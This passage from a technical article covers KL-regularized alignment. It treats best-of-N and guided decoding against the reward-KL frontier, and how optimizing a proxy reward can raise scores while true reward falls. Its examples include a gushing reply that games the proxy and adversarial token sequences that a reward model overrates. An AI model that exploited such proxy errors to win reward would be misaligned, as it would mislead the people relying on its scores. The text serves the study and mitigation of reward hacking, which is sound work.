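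With normally distributed rewards, the two divergences are equal and the gain is 2β × KL. The average gain per nat is then exactly twice the marginal gain, which implies that the total gain grows with the square root of KL. Monteiro Paes and colleagues present their formula as an improvement on the square-root bound, but the formula holds only for the tilted distribution, whereas the bound also covers suboptimal policies.

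The formula is no help in computing the gain, because both divergences involve π*. The same paper therefore rewrites the gain as a covariance under the base model:

reward gain = Cov_ref( r, exp(λr)/Z(x) )

The second quantity is the ratio of tilted to base probability, which averages 1 under the base model. The covariance is therefore the tilted expected reward (the base-model average of r times this ratio) minus the base model's expected reward.

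### Estimating the frontier without steering anything

Since the covariance needs only base-model responses, a developer can estimate the whole frontier before building a guided decoder or tuning a model:

1. Draw n responses to a prompt from the base model and score them.
2. Choose a λ. Give each response the weight exp(λr), and divide the weights by their total.
3. Subtract the plain average of the rewards from the weighted average. This estimates the gain.
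4. Multiply the weighted average by λ and subtract the log of the mean of exp(λr). This estimates the KL divergence.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for other weights, using the same responses.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. Large weights need more samples because a few high rewards dominate the averages. In their tests, using 10 or 100 samples per prompt underestimated the reward and made the frontier end too early, while the curves for 1,000 and 10,000 samples were nearly the same over most of the range.

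The KL estimate in step 4 also can't exceed log n, which it reaches when a single response has all the weight. For 10,000 samples, that limit is 9.21 nats.

### Best-of-N and tuned models against the frontier

The same paper compares four methods with the frontier on two tasks. In the first, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model summarizes Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. In the second, Zephyr-7B has to respond safely to BeaverTails prompts meant to elicit harmful text. The paper estimates the frontier from 10,000 responses per prompt, using weights from 0.1 to 100.

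The table gives each method's highest reward gain at any divergence within the frontier's range, after a search over training settings. Best-of-N uses N up to 10,000. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement-learning methods with a KL penalty, and DPO trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia-1B | BeaverTails, Zephyr-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated frontier | 0.387 | 2.764 |
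| Best-of-N | 0.385 | 2.722 |
| GRPO | 0.282 | 2.117 |
| PPO | 0.214 | 2.084 |
| DPO | 0.218 | 1.690 |

Best-of-N stayed on or near the frontier at every divergence, while the three training methods stayed well below it. The plots omit the two best PPO runs on TL;DR, with gains of 0.214 and 0.212, because they were too noisy. Five training runs with different random seeds gave similar curves on BeaverTails but varied more on TL;DR, where the area under PPO's curve ranged from 1.7 to 2.4.

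The agreement between best-of-N and the frontier is weaker evidence at the right-hand end of the plots. Nearly all the weight in step 2 falls on the best of the 10,000 samples there, so the estimated frontier is almost the same as best-of-10,000. The BeaverTails frontier stops at 9.14 nats, just short of the 9.21 maximum for this sample size, so the true frontier may lie higher at that end. The agreement is real evidence in the middle of the range, where the estimate is more reliable. Underestimating the frontier also wouldn't undermine the finding that the trained models fall short of it, since a higher frontier would only widen the gap.

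Monteiro Paes and colleagues attribute the shortfall to a structural limitation of these training methods. That seems too strong, because they also cite work that closed the gap between reinforcement learning and best-of-N by calibrating the reward. The gap may also arise because a trained network must generalize to new prompts, while best-of-N searches separately for each one, and because DPO doesn't train on the reward model used to score its outputs. The results show that these particular runs used their KL divergence inefficiently.

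Best-of-N pays for its efficiency in computation. Reaching the far end of the frontier took almost 10,000 responses for each answer.

### The divergence of best-of-N

Best-of-N has no weight, so comparing it with the frontier requires another way to find its divergence. Papers commonly use the formula

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

We can derive the formula by replacing each response's reward with its rank u, the share of base-model responses that score lower. If no two responses tie and each is individually very improbable, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the base model, so its density is 1. The best of N responses has rank u with density N × u^(N−1). The divergence is the average of the log ratio of these densities, log N + (N − 1) × log u, over best-of-N responses. Log u averages −1/N over those responses, so the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N.

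Beirami and colleagues show that the formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N is in general only an upper bound, although many earlier papers had treated it as exact. In their simplest counterexample, two responses are equally likely, so the divergence can't exceed log 2 (0.69 nats), but the formula grows without limit as N increases. Mroueh proves that the formula is exact when rewards vary continuously and each reward belongs to only one response.

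The bound is looser when the same response turns up more often among the N samples. If the base model gives no response a probability above δ, the bound is too high by at most 2N(N − 1)δ, which is negligible for long, varied answers. If N is large enough for the samples to include the best response many times, the error is about log(N × p) − 1, where p is that response's base probability. This typically happens with short factual answers. When Beirami and colleagues asked a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model a question like "What is the capital of France?", the bound was already loose at N ≈ 20. They propose an estimate that also uses the base probability of the chosen response, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues use it for their plots.

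In the example with three replies, the chance that the best of N is no better than polite is exactly 0.95^N, and the chance that it is curt is 0.70^N.

| N | Expected reward | True KL | KL by the formula | Highest possible reward at the true KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 1.56 | 1.58 | 1.84 | 1.60 |
| 100 | 1.99 | 2.95 | 3.62 | 1.99 |

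Best-of-4 falls 0.05 short of the frontier. A plot that used the formula's KL of 0.64 nats would show a shortfall of 0.17 instead. Published curves that rely on the formula therefore understate how well best-of-N does.

### Why best-of-N comes so close

Without ties, best-of-N multiplies the base probability of a response by N × u^(N−1), where u is the response's rank. This factor equals N × exp((N − 1) × log u), which is an exponential tilt with a guidance weight of N − 1 and a reward of log u. Best-of-N is therefore exactly optimal for log u rather than for the original reward, though both put responses in the same order.

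How closely best-of-N matches the tilted distribution depends on the shape of the original reward. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* proves that, without ties, the two distributions are identical only if the reward is a constant plus a multiple of log u. Such a reward has a maximum, and the share of responses below any level shrinks exponentially as the level drops. If the reward is log u itself, best-of-5 is the tilted distribution for λ = 4. According to the same paper, for a reward of this form on d equally likely responses, the divergence between the two distributions shrinks as 1/d². With N = 10 and d = 10, it is about 0.002 nats.

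Best-of-n can come close to the tilted distribution for other rewards too. Suppose the reward is u itself, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Best-of-4 has an expected reward of 0.800 at a KL divergence of 0.64 nats, and the tilted distribution reaches 0.804 at the same divergence. A sampler that keeps drawing until the reward passes a threshold reaches only 0.735 at that divergence, because it excludes the worst responses but doesn't distinguish among the rest. Beirami and colleagues point out that threshold sampling nonetheless raises the reward more for a given amount of computation.

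Yang and colleagues also compared best-of-N with the tilted distribution numerically, at equal KL from the base model, using random base models and rewards. With more than 1,000 possible responses, the divergence of best-of-N from the tilted distribution never exceeded 0.01 nats for N up to 1,000. With fewer than 10 responses, it stayed below 0.5 nats.

### Long responses

The theoretical results on long responses assume that N grows with length. Yang and colleagues consider responses of m tokens, where the base model picks each token independently and the reward is a sum over tokens. They set N = exp(mδ), so that best-of-N and the tilted distribution are both allowed a KL divergence of δ nats per token from the base model. As m grows, the two distributions converge to the same reward per token, and the divergence between them per token goes to zero.

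Real language models don't pick tokens independently, so *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* extends the result to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. The reward must still be a sum of local terms, each depending on two neighboring contexts. The paper builds a matrix by multiplying each step's probability by exp(λ × that step's reward). The log of the matrix's largest eigenvalue, Λ(λ), replaces the single-token A(λ). The reward per token is Λ′(λ), and the KL divergence per token is λΛ′(λ) − Λ(λ).

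Both results have limits. Only the divergence per token has to vanish, so the total divergence over a whole response can still grow. Many rewards, such as a judgment of whether an answer is helpful, aren't sums of local terms. N also grows exponentially with length. At 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token response needs about 22,000 draws, and at 0.1 nats it needs about 485 million.

Mroueh gives a bound for finite N, but it is too large to be useful. For rewards between −1 and 1 and λ = 1, the upper bound on the difference between the two distributions is at least 12 nats, although each is within half a nat of the base model.

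### What carries over to token-level guidance

The ceilings apply to every distribution over responses, so they also limit a decoder that steers token by token. The other guarantees don't hold for token-level guidance with an approximate scorer. The weight no longer determines the reward or the divergence through A(λ), and the decoder may be far from the frontier or from best-of-N. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave penalties on per-token KL to future work.

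The crude scorer from earlier, which gives 0 to all unfinished text, shows how large the gap can be. At λ = 1, decoding with it gains 0.06 units of reward for 0.03 nats of divergence. The tilted distribution gains 0.15 at the same divergence, with a weight of only 0.39. However large λ gets, the crude decoder's expected reward can't exceed 0.60, because the scorer doesn't affect the choice between "Noted" and "Sorry". At that limit the divergence is 0.54 nats, where the expected reward on the frontier is 1.05.

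One can partly check whether a decoder's λ behaves as 1/β by measuring the reward and the whole-response KL at two weights and dividing the increase in reward by the increase in KL. For the tilted distribution, this ratio always lies between the two values of 1/λ. In the example, the ratio from λ = 1 to λ = 2 is 0.67, which is between 0.5 and 1. A decoder whose reward falls as the weight rises, as can happen with average-reward guidance, fails the check.

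However, a decoder can pass this test and still be far from the frontier. The crude scorer passes at every pair of weights because it tilts the words after "Sorry" exactly and does not tilt the first word. Detecting its error requires comparing its reward with the estimated frontier's reward at the same KL divergence.

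## Choosing the weight when the reward is only a proxy

The reward that guides a decoder is usually a proxy reward, a learned approximation of the true reward, which is what the developer wants. Even with exact sampling from the tilted distribution, raising λ guarantees an increase only in the proxy reward. The true reward can rise at first and then fall, so the best λ may be well below the largest feasible value.

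### The covariance of true and proxy reward

Suppose the decoder tilts the base model by exp(λ × proxy). Raising λ slightly changes each response's log-probability at a rate equal to its proxy reward minus the current average. Responses with above-average proxy reward therefore gain probability, and the rest lose it. Multiplying these changes by the true reward and adding them up gives

d/dλ E_λ[true] = Cov_λ(true, proxy)

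where E_λ and Cov_λ are the average and covariance under the tilted distribution at the current λ. The expected proxy reward still never falls as λ grows, but the expected true reward rises only while the covariance is positive. A proxy that agrees well with the true reward on ordinary base-model responses can still disagree with it on the responses that a strongly guided decoder writes.

We can see this by adding a fourth reply to the earlier example, a gushing apology that ignores the complaint. It has a base probability of 0.001, a proxy reward of 4 and a true reward of 0. The curt reply's probability drops to 0.699 so that the probabilities still sum to 1. For the other three replies, the proxy equals the true reward.

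| λ | Probability of gushing reply | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward | Covariance | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 1.63 | 0.17 | 1.67 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 1.34 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 2.33 | 0.88 | −0.51 | 2.55 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 3.69 | 0.24 | −0.43 | 5.83 |

The true reward peaks at λ ≈ 1.63, and above λ ≈ 2.8 the decoder does worse than the base model. If the gushing reply were one tenth as likely, the best weight would be 2.31, and the true reward there would be 1.36.

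A developer who also charges β per nat of divergence should stop earlier. The KL divergence grows at the rate λ × Var_λ(proxy), so true reward minus the KL penalty is highest where

λ = (1/β) × Cov_λ(true, proxy) / Var_λ(proxy)

The fraction is the slope of a regression of true reward on proxy reward under the tilted distribution. If the proxy is exact, the slope is 1 and the best weight is λ = 1/β. In the example with β = 1, the best weight is about 0.74 rather than 1. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, the slope is 0.5 at every λ. The best weight is then half of 1/β, even though the true reward never falls as λ increases.

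### The loss from following the proxy

Let the error be the proxy reward minus the true reward. Since exp(λ × proxy) equals exp(λ × true) × exp(λ × error), following the proxy amounts to tilting by the true reward and then again by the error. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive the resulting loss of true reward, compared with following the true reward at the same λ. Their Proposition 3 writes it as a covariance under the base model, which simplifies to

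loss = −Cov_true( true, exp(λ × error) / E_true[exp(λ × error)] )

where Cov_true and E_true refer to the distribution tilted by the true reward. The loss is large when the proxy overrates responses whose true reward is low.

In the example, only the gushing reply has an error, so its probability gets an extra factor of exp(4λ), which is 55 at λ = 1 and 2,981 at λ = 2. The loss is 0.02 at λ = 1, 0.50 at λ = 2 and 1.51 at λ = 3. Monteiro Paes and colleagues say that the gap grows exponentially with the error and with 1/β. That description fits the factor better than it fits the loss, which can't exceed the range of the true reward (here, 2).

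The formula requires the true reward, so a developer who has only the proxy can't rely on it for a warning. But with a trusted judge in place of the true reward, the developer can use the formula to compare candidate reward models before steering, by scoring the same set of base-model responses with the judge and with each candidate.

### Averaging several reward models

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also analyze reward ensembles, which average the scores of n reward models. They assume that rewards are bounded and that the models are drawn independently from the same distribution, for example by repeating the training run. As n grows, the expected true reward approaches what the decoder would get by following the average over that whole distribution, with an error that shrinks as 1/√n. If that average equals the true reward, the loss from using a proxy shrinks to zero as n grows.

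Suppose one of four reward models gives the gushing reply 4 and the other three correctly give it 0. The average is 1, and at λ = 2 the reply's probability is 0.14%, compared with 36% under the mistaken model alone. If all four models give it 4, the average is also 4 and the probability stays at 36%. Shared errors are likely when the models start from the same pretrained network, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues use this to explain the "herding" that Eisenstein and colleagues observed in ensembles. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no ensemble experiments.

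Under their bound for a fixed λ, an accurate proxy guarantees little at large weights. The difference in true reward between two tilted policies is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the true reward times the root-mean-square difference between the two guiding rewards. If those rewards lie between −1 and 1, the constant can be as large as λ × exp(2λ), which is 7.4 at λ = 1 and about 11,900 at λ = 4.

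### When the true reward has to fall

An imperfect proxy doesn't always cause a decline in true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a proxy that is too high by a constant, which still ranks every response correctly. As λ becomes very large, the decoder ends up choosing the response with the highest proxy reward every time. If that response's true reward is lower than the expected true reward at some smaller λ, raising λ far enough beyond that value will lower the expected true reward.

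Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, distinguish four patterns as optimization of the proxy increases: the true reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall ("reward hacking"), or fall and then rise ("reward grokking"). They determine the pattern from the slope of the true reward at the lowest and highest proxy scores. For a decoder that starts from the base model, though, whether the true reward rises or falls at first depends on its covariance with the proxy over all base-model responses.

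They also state a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, the curve has at most one turning point under exponential tilting or best-of-N, but this is too general. If the example had a fifth reply with a base probability of 10⁻¹², a proxy reward of 8 and a true reward of 2, the expected true reward would still peak near λ = 1.63, but it would then fall to about 0.05 near λ = 4 and turn back up toward 2. The theorem holds for these methods if the true reward changes direction only once as the proxy reward rises.

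Aminian and colleagues take a different approach and bound the regret, the gap between the highest possible true reward and the expected true reward of the method. They study soft best-of-N, which draws N base-model responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ × proxy). As N grows, this approaches the tilted distribution, and the regret is at most

√ε_λ × (√C_proxy + √C_true) + log(C_true)/λ

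Here C_proxy is 1 divided by the base model's probability of the responses with the highest proxy reward, and C_true is defined the same way for the true reward. The term ε_λ is a weighted average of the squared error. It equals the mean squared error at λ = 0, then gives more weight to large errors as λ grows and approaches the largest squared error. The first part of the bound therefore rises with λ while the second falls, which suggests that an intermediate weight is best.

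The bound assumes nonnegative, bounded rewards and is too loose for choosing λ. In the four-reply example, its lowest value is about 27, although the regret can't exceed 2. It reaches that value at λ ≈ 0.2, while the best weight is 1.63.

Their experiment agrees with the general idea. A 1-billion-parameter model answered prompts designed to elicit unsafe text, and another language model judged the answers. With a weak reward model, best-of-N got worse at large N, and favoring the highest-scoring of the N responses less strongly reduced the decline.

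### Measurements of the rise and fall

The classic measurement comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and used it to label 100,000 comparisons. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels and optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true reward followed these curves:

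best-of-N: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-N curve peaks at a KL divergence of (a/(2b))². Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher peaks, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

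Gao and colleagues point out that independent, normally distributed noise can't produce such a decline. The proxies must therefore have had errors of another kind, like the one in the example.

They found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N to reach the same reward, so a safe KL for one method may be wrong for the other. They also found that adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning didn't improve the true reward at a given KL. The penalty only stopped the policy from moving further, much as ending the training early would. They warn that this second result may depend on the training settings.

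*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgment of which response was better as the true reward.

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data to the theory. They model true rewards as independent normal variables with standard deviation σ, and prove that the gain can't exceed roughly

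σ × √(2 × min(K, log(pM)))

where K is the KL budget, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes log(pM), a larger budget can't raise this ceiling, because the data don't contain enough information about which responses are best.

They tested the predicted dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and applied both best-of-N and exponential tilting to them. For the smallest proxy and best-of-N, fitting the peak true reward to √(log M) gave an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.990 for log M and 0.803 for √M. √(log M) was more clearly the best fit for the larger proxies. Tilting gave nearly the same results as best-of-N, so this is the most direct evidence about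 λ itself.

If the best budget grows like log(pM), it increases by about 6.2 nats when the number of comparisons goes from 600 to 300,000. The theory doesn't give the budget at 600 comparisons, because p is unknown for real prompts.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A more basic objection is that a KL penalty may give no protection at all. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for proxy errors with heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are more common than under any exponential distribution. Some policies then have an arbitrarily high expected proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model, but no more true reward than the base model. They work like the policy described earlier that copies the base model 9,999 times in 10,000. Lowering λ doesn't help, because no tilted distribution exists at any positive λ.

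They also prove that if the error is independent of the true reward, both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the expected true reward grows without limit as β approaches 0. The example of the gushing reply shows why independence matters. The proxy reward in that example is bounded, but the error raises the score of a bad response, so the true reward still collapses.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked approximately normal in most tests, but one test on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model scores too highly. The best one had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the base model, so a policy that wrote it 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 units of reward and diverge from the base model by about 13 nats of KL. Current reward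 models may therefore not have this problem, but the tests covered only two models, and light-tailed scores don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

One option is to bound the reward, which rules out the catastrophic case. A well-placed bound can also help with ordinary errors. In the example, capping the proxy at 2 keeps the gushing reply below 2% at every λ, and the true reward then approaches 1.96. But this requires knowing where to put the cap, because it also removes any real differences between responses that score above it.

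Another reply is to use a different divergence. The earlier policy, which raises the probability of a set of extreme responses from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁴, has a KL divergence below 0.004 nats but a Rényi divergence of order 2 of about 23 nats, because the Rényi divergence gives much more weight to large probability ratios. In simulations with heavy-tailed proxies, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) found that the true reward rose and then fell under a KL penalty, while higher-order Rényi penalties kept the proxy and true rewards more closely aligned. But the optimum under such a penalty is not an exponential tilt, so guided decoding can't sample from it by adding λ × score to the log-probabilities, even with a perfect prefix scorer.

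A developer can also change the reward instead of the penalty. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the proxy to avoid overrating unfamiliar responses. Policies trained on the ordinary proxy did much worse without a KL penalty than with one, but with the pessimistic proxy the penalty was unnecessary. These results come from training policies on the reward, so they are only indirect evidence about guided decoding at large λ.

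### Testing several weights against better judgments

The most direct way to choose λ is to generate responses at several weights, have people or a stronger model judge them, and keep the weight with the best result. Liu and colleagues' sweep over mixing weights, described earlier, was of this kind, and retraining confirmed what it suggested. This works for any decoder, including one whose prefix scorer is wrong, because it tests the responses users will see. However, every weight requires a new set of responses and judgments. With 1,000 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so the test can't separate weights of similar quality.

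Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, needs only one set of judgments:

1. Draw responses from the base model, and score each with both the proxy and the true reward.
2. Replace each proxy score by its percentile among the base-model responses.
3. Search for the weight at which the covariance of true reward and percentile is zero, after reweighting the responses for that λ.

The resulting λ applies to percentiles, so a decoder that uses raw proxy scores can't use it unchanged. The zero-covariance condition is exact for the tilted distribution but approximate for soft best-of-N with finite N, where the relevant covariance is the average within each set of N candidates.

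In a controlled test, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy disagree with the true reward only on its top 5% of 60,000 responses. From about N = 50 onward, true reward was about 10% higher with soft best-of-N at the chosen λ than with ordinary best-of-N. In a second test, they trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels flipped. With the chosen λ, true reward reached its peak and did not decline afterward. When a proxy was always misleading, the best λ was 0.

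Reusing base-model responses can miss rare errors. A sample of 100 responses has only a 10% chance of including the gushing reply. Without it, the covariance stays positive at every λ, so according to the calculation, raising the weight always helps. A developer should therefore also judge some fresh responses generated at the chosen weight. The gushing reply would appear in 17% of them at λ = 1.63, and more often at higher weights.

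### Converting a KL budget or a reward target

A developer who already has a KL budget can use the frontier estimator described earlier to find the matching λ. This requires about 1,000 base-model responses per prompt and their proxy scores, but no true-reward labels.

The budget is hard to choose. Gao and colleagues found that the true reward peaked at almost the same KL for two sizes of language model, so a budget measured once may carry over to a similar setup with the same method and proxy. A general rule of thumb is less reliable. In the example, the peak is at about 1.3 nats, but the divergence can't exceed log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, so the 10-nat limit that Mudgal and colleagues used for their comparisons would allow any λ.

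*Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) sets a target for the expected reward instead. For each prompt, it uses the smallest λ that reaches the target, and the resulting policy has the smallest KL divergence of any policy that reaches it. Prompts that the base model already handles well get little or no steering. The method was designed for image models, and it assumes that a given score means the same thing for every prompt, which comparison-trained reward models don't guarantee. A target that is too high also pushes λ past the peak. In the example, an expected proxy reward of 2 requires λ ≈ 1.8.

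### Calibrating the weight together with a temperature

Holding the base model's temperature fixed may be an unnecessary restriction. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, by Wang and colleagues, samples responses with probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x)^α × exp(λ × proxy)

and chooses α and λ together by gradient ascent on the true reward of a small labeled set. Raising α makes the decoder rely more on the base model's own confidence. As with other changes of temperature, λ is then no longer 1/β for the proxy reward alone.

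They tested this on multiple-choice science questions, 200 for calibration and 4,041 for evaluation, using a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model and an artificial proxy whose accuracy they could vary. The model alone was right 63.4% of the time when sampling and 66.1% when always choosing its most likely answer. The calibrated combination generally did better than either the model or the proxy alone. Fixing α at 1 and keeping λ from going below 0 is essentially HedgeTune. Under those constraints, calibration set λ to 0 once the proxy's accuracy fell to 40%, roughly the level of guessing. Below that accuracy, negative weights helped because an answer the proxy favored was more likely to be wrong.

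A second experiment combined four small language models on grade-school math problems. One model wrote up to 200 solutions, and a weighted sum of all four models' average log-probabilities determined which one was chosen. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The best-of-N column uses the scoring rule that worked best for each model.

| Model writing the solutions | One sample | Best-of-N | Calibrated, sampled | Calibrated, highest score |
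|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 64.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 83.9 | 84.3 |

Most of the improvement over one sample comes from choosing among many solutions. Calibration adds 1 to 3 points when the highest-scoring solution is chosen, but it adds nothing for the strongest model.

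Wang and colleagues also calculate how much correlated errors limit the benefit of combining scorers. In their model, ten equally good scorers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are only as useful as 1.8 independent ones, and adding more scorers with the same correlation never raises that figure above 2.

Calibrating on 200 responses to each of 200 prompts requires 40,000 true-reward scores. Both experiments had answer keys, which can supply these scores automatically, but for helpfulness or tone, people or a stronger model would have to judge every response. Exact sampling was possible in the first experiment only because each answer was a single letter, so neither experiment tests calibrated weights in a decoder that steers long text token by token.
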